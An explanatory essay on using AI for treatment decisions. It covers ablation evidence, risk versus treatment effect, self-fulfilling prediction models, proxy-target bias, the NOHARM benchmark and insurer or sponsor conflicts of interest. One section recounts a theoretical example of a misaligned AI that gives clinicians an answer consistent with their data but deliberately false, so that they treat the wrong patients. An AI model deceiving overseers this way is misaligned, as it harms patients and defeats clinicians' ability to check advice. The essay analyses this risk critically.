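# Using AI for medical treatment decisions when clinicians cannot verify whose interests it serves

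## What clinicians can and cannot check in a treatment recommendation

Clinicians and hospitals increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which patients should receive a treatment. The software may estimate a patient's risk of stroke, predict how well a procedure will work, or answer a typed question with a full management plan. A clinician can compare the facts in the output with the patient's chart, and a hospital can compare the software's past predictions with what happened. It is much harder to establish that a treatment will help a particular patient, or that the recommendation was made for the patient's benefit rather than for another purpose, such as lowering the insurer's bill.

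### From patient data to outcome

Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, shows where the difficulties arise. Cardiologists treat it with drugs or with catheter ablation, in which they pass a thin tube through a vein into the heart and destroy small areas of tissue that trigger the abnormal rhythm. Suppose a 68-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure, diabetes, high cholesterol and sleep apnoea. Her hospital record contains her diagnoses, heart tracings, scans and drug list. Software uses some of this information to produce an output, such as a 30% chance that the arrhythmia will return within a year of ablation, or a sentence recommending the procedure. Her cardiologist weighs that output against the guidelines, the examination and what she wants, and they decide together. Over the following months, staff record whether the arrhythmia returns, and that result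 may help to train the next model.

The main evidence on this decision comes from CABANA, the largest randomised trial of ablation against drug therapy, with 2,204 patients. *Cabins, castles, and constant hearts* reports that over a median of about four years, 8.0% of the ablation group and 9.2% of the drug group died or had a disabling stroke, serious bleeding or a cardiac arrest. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of these events in the two groups, was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.15 according to *Catheter ablation of atrial fibrillation*. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no difference between the groups. Ablation also caused haematomas in 2.3% of patients and tamponade, a build-up of fluid around the heart that stops it from filling, in 0.8%.

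An average like this can hide the fact that a treatment helps some patients and harms others. Chen, Soler-Espejo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between comorbidity burden and outcomes of catheter ablation vs. medical therapy*, divided the CABANA patients by how many other illnesses they had. Among the 736 with four or more, the hazard ratio was 0.62, in favour of ablation. Among the 1,468 with fewer, it was 1.16, with a confidence interval that included no effect. The researchers chose the cut-off of four after the trial's data were available, so a new trial would need to confirm the difference.

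Guidelines do not settle the question either. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2023 American guidelines give ablation their strongest recommendation for younger, relatively healthy patients with intermittent fibrillation and symptoms, and a weaker one for older patients with several illnesses. The 2024 European guidelines do not make this distinction. The woman in the example is therefore in a group for which the re-analysis favoured ablation but the American guidelines recommend it less strongly.

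### Three kinds of system

An outcome prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the chance of an outcome. Cardiologists have built many that predict whether fibrillation will return after ablation. For example, the model in *Combining clinical and left atrial electromechanical remodelling data* uses age, weight, high blood pressure and two measurements of the left atrium (an upper chamber of the heart).

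Researchers judge such models mainly on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, usually reported as the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the model scores a patient who has the outcome above one who does not. Suppose a model predicted a 60% and a 30% risk for two patients whose fibrillation returned, and 40% and 10% for two whose fibrillation did not. It ranked three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk should relapse. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If someone halved every prediction of a well-calibrated model, its AUC would stay the same, but about 30 of every 100 patients now given a 15% risk would still relapse.

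The left-atrium model reached an AUC of 0.73 in its test patients, with an interval from 0.55 (little better than chance) to 0.89 (very good). Its predictions only partly matched the observed rates. *Five-variable nomogram including PR interval and left atrial appendage flow velocity* describes a stronger model, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.82 in validation patients and predictions that closely matched the observed rates.

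It also matters whether a model's errors are random or systematic. If a group of patients has a true risk of 20% and the model predicts 10% for half of them and 30% for the other half, with no pattern to it, the errors are random and average out across the group. If the model predicts 10% for every patient with kidney disease when their true risk is 20%, the error is systematic. Clinicians would expect ten events among 100 such patients and see twenty, and the same would happen with the next hundred. An opposite error in another group can cancel this one in the overall figures, making the model look well calibrated.

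Even an excellent model of recurrence after ablation covers only one side of the choice between ablation and drugs. *Comparative study of 11 machine learning algorithms for predicting recurrence risk* used data from 438 patients, and *Machine learning-based prediction model for recurrence after radiofrequency catheter ablation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used data from 430. All of these patients had ablation, so the data don't show how they would have done on drugs.

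Models that estimate treatment effects address that comparison, because a treatment effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with the treatment and without it. A patient needs a treatment if they would do better with it, by their own interests. Suppose the woman would rate her next five years at 7 out of 10 after ablation and 5 on drugs. The effect is +2, so she needs ablation. Another patient, who would rate his next five years at 7 after ablation and 8 on drugs, does not need it, although his result after the procedure would be just as good as hers. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, formally states the goal as finding the rule π, mapping a patient's characteristics X to a treatment T, that maximises the expected value of the patient's utility, U(T, X). That utility covers side effects as well as strokes and heart attacks, and patients weigh these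 differently.

Ngufor, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a machine learning method of this type in *Identifying treatment heterogeneity in atrial fibrillation*. When such a model learns from hospital records rather than a randomised trial, its builders must assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If wealthier patients have ablation more often, and also live longer for other reasons, ablation will look better than it is. Records with no measure of wealth give no sign of this bias, and Weisenthal stresses that nobody can verify the assumption from the data alone.

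A large language model (LLM), which learns from text and answers in prose, can recommend a treatment outright. Some clinical products add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches medical articles and guidelines and bases its answer on what it finds. An LLM's paragraph on ablation may combine a prediction, an assumption about the treatment effect and a judgement about what matters to the patient, without giving a separate figure for any of them. LLMs also learn partly by imitation. In Weisenthal's analysis, a system that imitates clinicians learns what they usually do, and its training objective does not include whether their patients did well.

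### Facts, predictions, benefit and aims

Checking the facts is the easiest part. The cardiologist can open the chart to see whether the woman has diabetes and the guideline to see what it recommends. This takes minutes and requires looking at only one patient's case. But it only catches errors in what the recommendation contains. If the software leaves out a necessary blood test, the clinician has no statement to look up.

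Comparing predictions with outcomes takes time and many patients. If a model predicts a 30% chance that an arrhythmia will recur, one patient's outcome cannot show that the prediction was wrong. Only the recurrence rate among many patients with the same prediction can show that. A cardiologist who sees a dozen such patients in a year learns little, because anything from one to seven recurrences would be unremarkable if the true risk were 30%. A large hospital, or several hospitals together, can collect enough cases.

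Nobody can observe whether the treatment helps this patient, however long they wait. If the woman has ablation and her rhythm stays normal, nobody can see how she would have done on drugs over the same year. Trying the drugs afterwards would not show this, because she would be older and her heart would already have been treated. A randomised trial compares groups instead, so it gives an average effect. In CABANA, about 9 patients in 100 had a serious event on drugs and about 8 in 100 after ablation. Those totals would fit if ablation spared one patient and harmed nobody, or if it spared all nine and caused events in eight others who would have stayed well on drugs. Dividing patients into narrower groups, as Chen and colleagues did, gives an average over patients more like the woman, but it cannot show the effect on her. CABANA's average is also harder to interpret because 27.5% of the drug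 group went on to have ablation.

Correct facts and accurate predictions do not show whether a system is aligned, meaning that its recommendation aims at the patient's interests, or misaligned, meaning that it aims at something else. For example, two systems could read the same chart correctly and both accurately predict a 30% chance of recurrence, yet recommend different treatments. If the hospital earns more from procedures, a system that favours the hospital's revenue would recommend ablation, while one that favours reducing the insurer's costs would recommend drugs.

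*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a theoretical paper that uses ablation as its running example, shows that a recommendation can agree with established medical data and still be harmful. Suppose clinicians know that 40 in 100 patients need a treatment. They give the AI a new attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, without knowing how it relates to need. The smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in that group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches everything the clinicians know. If they act on it, they treat the 60 patients who do not need the treatment and none of the 40 who do. The example assumes an AI that knows the truth and aims to do harm, so it is a worst case and does not describe any product. But the same weakness exists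 whenever clinicians ask for advice about relationships they have not yet established, because they cannot use existing data to rule out a false answer.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the system

A doctor who doubts a recommendation can work through the case alone and compare answers. This is a good test if the doctor is at least as capable as the system, which is harder to assume with LLMs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use LLMs, and that developers expect them to review every output and take responsibility for it.

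The NOHARM benchmark measures how often AI advice could hurt a patient if a clinician simply followed it. The Stanford-led team started from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice. They selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. They then made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 cases. For the original 100, they compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, according to whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm. Recommending a low-rated action counts as an error of commission, and leaving out a high-rated one counts as an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three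 physicians rated it so.

In the current results, from May and June 2026, 20 LLMs and four clinical RAG products made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The RAG products had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which checking the stated facts cannot catch. Wu and colleagues also observe that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

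In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with precautions, partly because that was what she wanted, and the researchers present this as the weaker answer. Both plans are fluent and specific, and a generalist who needed to ask the question would have little basis for choosing between them.

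These percentages describe potential harm on selected, puzzling outpatient cases, not rates of injury in practice. The automated grader was strict and often marked an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The benchmark measures agreement with specialists, most of them from academic centres, and does not track patient outcomes. Actions that the specialists rated as uncertain carry no harm grade, so a system could favour someone other than the patient when recommending them without the benchmark counting any harm.

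The team also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians, each of whom wrote management plans for six of the cases. For two cases they used conventional resources without AI, for two they had a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Plans scored higher when the physicians had access to AI, but still below those of the leading LLMs working alone. When physicians used the AI, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

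For most of these physicians, redoing the case would not have been a reliable check. They would have found differences between their plan and the model's without learning which plan was wrong, and the physician's plan was on average the weaker. The researchers calculated that if each physician had added every one of the AI's suggestions to their own plan, the combined plan would have outscored both the physician and the AI as used, so the physicians were contributing things the model had missed. But the calculation assumes that they accept everything the AI proposes, so it shows what they would have gained by trusting the AI on these cases, not whether they could have told a good suggestion from a bad one. They would also have to contend with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence.

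Using a second model as the reviewer has a similar limit. When Wu and colleagues had LLMs revise one another's plans, the results improved only if a strong model reviewed last, and a team that reviewed in a poor order could do worse than a single model. Reviewing another model's work produced a gain 2.6 percentage points larger than self-review did, but the choice of final reviewer made a bigger difference.

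## Why a patient's predicted risk is not the same as need for treatment

Clinicians often use outcome prediction models by comparing a patient's predicted risk with a treatment threshold. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises clinicians to consider a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for anyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10% on a calculator called QRISK, as *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* describes. The rule relies on the assumption that patients at higher risk benefit more from the drug. This is roughly true for statins but can be badly wrong for other treatments, and clinicians can't tell that from a risk estimate, even an accurate one.

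### Risk, treatment effect and need

Y₀ is a patient's outcome without the treatment and Y₁ is the outcome with it, where 1 means the patient dies and 0 means the patient lives. For patients with characteristics x, the untreated risk is P(Y₀ = 1 | x), the share who would die without the treatment. The average treatment effect in the same group is P(Y₀ = 1 | x) − P(Y₁ = 1 | x), the net reduction in the share who die. Need also depends on side effects and whatever else matters to the patient, so a patient may not need a treatment that would lower their risk.

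Patients can rank differently by risk, treatment effect and need, as these invented figures show. The fifth column gives the smallest risk reduction for which each patient would accept the side effects.

| Patient | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Effect (points) | Smallest worthwhile effect (points) | Needs treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 2 | 1 | Yes, narrowly |
| B | 40% | 30% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
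| C | 20% | 5% | 15 | 18 | No |

Patient A has the highest predicted risk, followed by B and then C, but the order is reversed for treatment effect. Patient C would gain the most in survival but dislikes the side effects so much that the treatment is not worthwhile for C. If a hospital had one treatment place and ranked patients by risk, it would give the place to A and achieve very little.

Models trained on hospital records usually estimate a patient's risk under the care that similar patients received. *From algorithms to action* points out that such a model's predictions assume clinicians will keep making treatment decisions as they always have. If half the patients like B were treated, the records show a death rate of 35%, which is between the 40% they would face without treatment and the 30% they would face with it.

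Ranking by risk works if the treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, an assumption that *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* calls risk magnification. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks takes one patient from 20% to 15% and another from 8% to 6%, so the patient at higher risk gains more. The assumption fails when a patient's risk comes from something the treatment does not act on. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* (2025), a modelling study of Chinese adults, compared people aged 40 to 60 who qualified for a statin only by expected benefit with those who qualified only by risk. The first group had an average LDL cholesterol of 4.0 mmol/L and systolic blood pressure of 145 mmHg, while the second averaged 2.4 mmol/L and 165 mmHg. Statins lower LDL, so the risk rule was selecting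 people whose risk came largely from their blood pressure. The study calculated the benefits and did not observe them in patients.

How often a ranking by risk differs from a ranking by benefit depends on the treatment. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined five datasets and found that the relationship between risk and treatment effect varied among them, with much of the variation in effect unexplained by risk. But selecting people by their estimated treatment effect instead had at most mixed success. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024) reports that, among soldiers who might develop post-traumatic stress disorder, ranking by predicted risk identified those who would benefit about as well as ranking by estimated treatment effect did.

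Treatment effects are also much harder to estimate than risks, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that there can be moral reasons to put the people at greatest risk first, even if others would benefit more. A hospital may therefore have good reasons to rank patients by risk, but it still needs evidence about the treatment, which the risk model cannot provide.

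### How a harmful policy can improve a model's score

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stable or rising AUC can be falsely reassuring after a hospital starts using a model. Hospitals commonly rely on this check.

Their example concerns palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts want fewer patients to have it needlessly. A medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, reasoning that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly gives them a worse prognosis, and the centre stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours respond better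 to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited and still gives it to those who did not.

Suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gives everyone radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so 70 of those patients would survive without it too. Only 30 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive without it, so the new policy of withholding it from them reduces the total number of survivors from 120 to 100.

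Under the old policy, pairing every survivor with every patient who died gives 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. In 3,500 of them, the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,600, both patients had the same kind of tumour and the same score, so each pair is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore 5,800 / 9,600, or about 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients died, which gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The model ranked 4,900 of these correctly and 4,200 are ties, so its AUC rose to 0.70 even though more patients died.

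Van Amsterdam and colleagues generalise this. Their model predicts an outcome from an attribute that divides patients into two groups, and clinicians treat patients whose prediction exceeds a threshold. They call the model self-fulfilling if its AUC under this new policy is at least as high as under the old one, and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy. Their main theorem assumes that clinicians previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients has not changed. Under those conditions, a substantial set of models is both self-fulfilling and harmful.

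If a model predicts survival, clinicians treat the patients with the better prognosis, and the treatment harms neither group, then the model is always self-fulfilling. Either the group with the good prognosis gains a treatment and does better, or the group with the poor prognosis loses one and does worse. Both changes widen the gap between the groups, which makes them easier to tell apart. Using the model to decide treatment causes harm exactly when it withdraws a treatment that helps or introduces one that hurts. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so even excellent accuracy at several outside hospitals does not guarantee that patients will benefit.

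Because only one group's treatment changes, the movement of the AUC shows whether that group did better or worse:

| What the model predicts, and whom clinicians now treat | Past policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; they treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome; they treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
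| A bad outcome; they treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; they treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row is the radiotherapy case, and the last covers many preventive treatments. If clinicians start giving an effective drug to patients the model rates at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that then dropped the model for poor performance would be removing a model that worked. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds,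 and the alert is counted as a false alarm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found in simulations that harmful self-fulfilling models do not require unusual circumstances. They appeared when treatment effects were moderate and when they were similar in the two groups. In some settings, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse.

### What calibration adds, and where the theorem stops

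A calibration check would have revealed the problem at the radiotherapy centre, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived after the change. The researchers prove that a model that is well calibrated before deployment stays so afterwards only if, for every group, either the treatment policy has stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes and is of no use for treatment decisions.

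This holds only for the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, even though 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that was not helping them. A loss of calibration does not always mean harm either, since an effective new treatment also makes the old predictions wrong. In the simple setting of the theorem, the direction of the error shows whether patients were harmed or helped, but in a real hospital, sicker patients or a change in some other treatment could produce the same error.

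The assumption that clinicians used to treat everyone or no one is the most restrictive, because it ensures that only one group's care changes. In a different hypothetical case, the centre can treat only 100 of its 200 patients and has been choosing them by lottery, half from each group. Radiotherapy now raises survival by 20 points in both groups, from 50% to 70% for slow-growing tumours and from 30% to 50% for fast-growing ones. Under the lottery, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive. If the centre then gives all 100 places to the slow-growing group, 70 and 30 survive. The AUC again rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but the total number of survivors is still 100. Ten more patients live in one group and ten fewer in the other, so neither of the table's labels, "harmful" or "beneficial", fits.

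Real models also use many attributes, some of them continuous, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. They offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals deployed without proper testing. For new models, they recommend randomised trials. Other researchers are developing monitoring methods that account for the treatments an alert triggers, as in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026).

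Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, replied to an article which argued that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or actively harmful. They call that conclusion overstated, because such models aim to estimate a patient's probability of an outcome and do not claim to show what would change it. This is a fair defence of a model that informs a patient about the future or helps a ward plan its staffing. The defence is weaker when the prediction decides who receives treatment, which is the only use the theorem covers. The two uses are hard to separate in practice, since a doctor who has read a bleak forecast may offer less treatment even without a formal rule.

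### When the next model learns from the result

Models are commonly retrained on new data when their predictions become outdated, but retraining can entrench a model's errors if the model has influenced treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO, and this patient and others like them die. A model retrained on those deaths then predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO technology may have improved enough to save them, but the hospital can't tell from its own records because it hasn't treated any of them with ECMO.

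Intensive care doctors face a version of this problem without AI. When tests suggest severe brain damage, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains why researchers then struggle to measure how accurate the tests are. Once life support is withdrawn, a patient who would have recovered has the same record as one who would have died anyway, a poor test result followed by death.

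*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that developers could partly remedy this by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and by looking for patients whom clinicians treated despite a poor forecast. The remedy depends on such patients existing, and a hospital will have fewer of them the more consistently it follows its model.

### Two models with the wrong target

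In the cases so far, the model predicted what its developers intended it to predict, and clinicians drew the wrong conclusion from the prediction. Developers can also train a model on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. It examined commercial software that American health systems used to select patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

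Cost can understate a patient's need, even though sick people use more care. In the study, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

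The usual checks would not have found the problem, because the software predicted cost accurately for both groups and did not use race. The researchers found it because they had a separate measure of illness to compare with the scores. Nothing in their data suggested that anyone had chosen cost to disadvantage Black patients, but an insurer that wanted to favour low-cost patients could use an equally accurate model.

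The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. Illness is a better target than cost, but it doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit from extra support. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that the sickest will gain the most.

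In the other case, the prediction target, death from pneumonia, looked beyond dispute. *Intelligible models for healthcare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the 1990s that trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network performed best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death.

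Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals knew the illness was dangerous for them and often sent them directly to intensive care, where treatment worked well. The model had estimated their risk with that care, but doctors deciding who could go home needed to know the risk without it. The researchers chose not to use the neural network because it had probably also learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, and perhaps had learned similar rules that nobody could read.

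In this case, if hospitals had sent asthma patients home and more of them had died, the model's AUC would have fallen because the deaths would have occurred among patients it rated as low-risk. The AUC does not reveal the harm from the radiotherapy model because the patients harmed are those it already predicted would die.

Caruana and colleagues' solution was a type of model that adds up separate contributions from each attribute and from some pairs of attributes, and displays each contribution as a graph. On the pneumonia data it was about as accurate as the best alternatives. Doctors could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and could remove that contribution. Leaving asthma out of the data before training would be riskier, because other attributes that are common in people with asthma could reproduce the pattern less visibly. The method also relies on a doctor recognising the mistake.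 Any doctor knows that asthma does not protect against pneumonia, but few would have a firm opinion on whether, for example, a slightly raised sodium level should increase or decrease a patient's predicted risk.

Similar errors have continued. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against Covid-19 models that count "death or intensive care" as a single outcome. A model trained on that outcome gives high risk scores to patients whom doctors prioritized for intensive care, whether or not they were close to death.

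Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a better method, prediction under intervention, in which a model estimates a patient's outcome under each specified treatment. Such models need large trials or unusually complete records, and adoption is slow. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026) found that most available models still estimate prognosis under the care that patients happened to receive. Balcarcel and colleagues also note that TRIPOD+AI, a standard guideline for reporting prediction models, does not require developers to say how treatment decisions might affect a model's performance after deployment.

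### Does imitating clinicians solve the treatment problem?

Weisenthal argues that LLMs do not avoid these difficulties by learning from text in which clinicians have already reached conclusions. A model trained purely to imitate is optimised to find the rule π that minimises KL(π, π₀), where π₀ is the behaviour of the people who wrote the text and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ. The patient's utility does not appear in this formula. He imagines a community of doctors who prescribe statins based on cholesterol alone. A model that copied them perfectly would do the same, regardless of how many patients had heart attacks.

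Commercial chatbots are trained further with rewards for answers that users like and penalties for straying too far from the text they learned to imitate. Weisenthal points out that this introduces the wrong utility for treatment decisions, because it measures a user's satisfaction with an answer rather than how a patient fares after a treatment.

An LLM trained on the radiotherapy centre's notes from after the policy change would learn to recommend radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours and to withhold it for fast-growing ones. Judged only on how well it imitated those notes, it would have no errors. So Weisenthal is right that imitation alone does not protect against a bad policy.

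General-purpose LLMs, however, are trained on trial reports, guidelines and explanations of how diseases work, which cover far more than one hospital's notes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite evidence from 1966 that fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. An LLM that had learned this could give better advice than the centre's own doctors. Weisenthal concedes much of this. He observes that doctors also rely on guidelines and rules of thumb, so a chatbot that does the same may sometimes do as well as they do. He compares this to asking a chatbot to guess the average blood pressure of the people in a room. The guess may beat a human's, but measuring everyone would be better than either. His argument therefore shows only that imitation does not guarantee good treatment decisions, but where medicine already has good evidence, the decisions may be very good.

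The leading LLMs' strong results on NOHARM cannot show whether the models' recommendations help patients, because a system that perfectly imitated the benchmark's specialists would get an excellent score whether or not the specialists' patients did well. Testing this would require comparing an LLM's recommendations with patient outcomes, or with the results of trials published after its training ended.

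Weak evidence suggests that LLMs inherit errors from shared sources. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that on the hardest questions, the models that failed all gave the same wrong answer. For instance, when asked for the smallest human chromosome, they chose 22, although 21 is smaller. The models may have learned the same misconception, but the evidence comes from only five questions, which the researchers identified afterwards.

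Weisenthal proposes adding outcomes to the training. Developers could link each treatment decision to later notes, for example by checking ten years after a statin prescription whether the patient had a heart attack or side effects, and how the patient felt about them. He sees two main obstacles. The first is that nobody may experiment on patients as freely as chatbot developers try out different answers on users and keep what works. The second is that existing records leave little to compare, because doctors who follow the same guideline treat similar patients alike. At the radiotherapy centre, the records after the policy change would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. Even with every outcome available, training a model on those records could not reveal that 20 more of these patients would have lived if treated.

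## Whose interests a recommendation can serve

Nobody stood to gain from the errors in the pneumonia and radiotherapy models. But a recommendation can also fail a patient because it serves an insurer, a drug maker or a hospital, or because the model weighs the patient's goals differently than the patient does. The evidence ranges from a criminal case, in which a company admitted taking money to influence prescriptions, to experiments on LLMs with biases that nobody seems to have intended.

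### The patient's interests and other people's

A patient's interests include their health, their priorities and the burdens they want to avoid. A professional singer may turn down an operation that most patients would accept, because it carries a small risk to her voice. A man who lives three hours from the hospital may prefer tablets to a slightly more effective weekly infusion. A recommendation that follows a patient's stated wish can still go against their interests if the patient has misunderstood the options.

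An insurer can gain when patients receive less care, and a hospital when they receive more, as in the ablation example. Drug makers profit from prescriptions. A chatbot's developer makes money when users return and loses money when they sue. These interests often coincide with the patient's. For example, if a cheap statin prevents a heart attack, the patient, the insurer and the manufacturer all benefit. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine a recommendation, but it does not show that the recommendation is wrong.

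A company can build software to benefit someone other than the patient, such as a paying sponsor. A general-purpose model can do the same by following an instruction, for example from a manager who wants fewer follow-up visits. Training can also leave a model with consistent priorities that nobody chose. Contracts and emails may reveal the sponsor, and a written instruction may reveal the manager's request, but unchosen priorities leave no such record, so researchers have to infer them from the model's decisions.

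### Software built for another party

Practice Fusion supplied doctors' practices with electronic health records software that displayed alerts suggesting care a patient might need. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, and that it had admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer. According to the department, Practice Fusion asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. It let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts, set the criteria for showing them and, in some cases, write the text. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

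The alert followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but it shows how little a doctor can learn from the screen about why an alert appears. Asking about pain is ordinary care, and a doctor who checked the chart could have found every stated fact correct. The company's dealings with the drug maker revealed the alert's purpose. A sponsor who influenced the training of an LLM could be harder to catch, since investigators would have no written rule to examine.

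Coverage tools are harder to judge, because insurers have a legitimate role in refusing care that would not help. One of the best-known disputes concerns nH Predict, from naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients and estimates how long they will need nursing or rehabilitation. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used these estimates to override doctors and cut off care that the patients' Medicare Advantage plans should have covered. (Medicare is the US public insurance programme, mainly for people over 65, and private insurers run its Advantage plans.)

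UnitedHealth denies this. It says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the plaintiffs' account is true.

The lawsuit's most quoted figure is the 90% error rate that the plaintiffs attribute to the tool. They base it on appeals, where about nine in ten denials were reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%. It could still be substantial, because sick and elderly people may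 give up on a good case.

The evidence that denials increased is firmer. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024) that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures do not establish that nH Predict caused the increase, or that the patients needed the care. Even a perfectly accurate estimate from nH Predict would not settle whether a patient needed the care, because how long similar patients stayed in a nursing home does not show whether this patient can safely go home.

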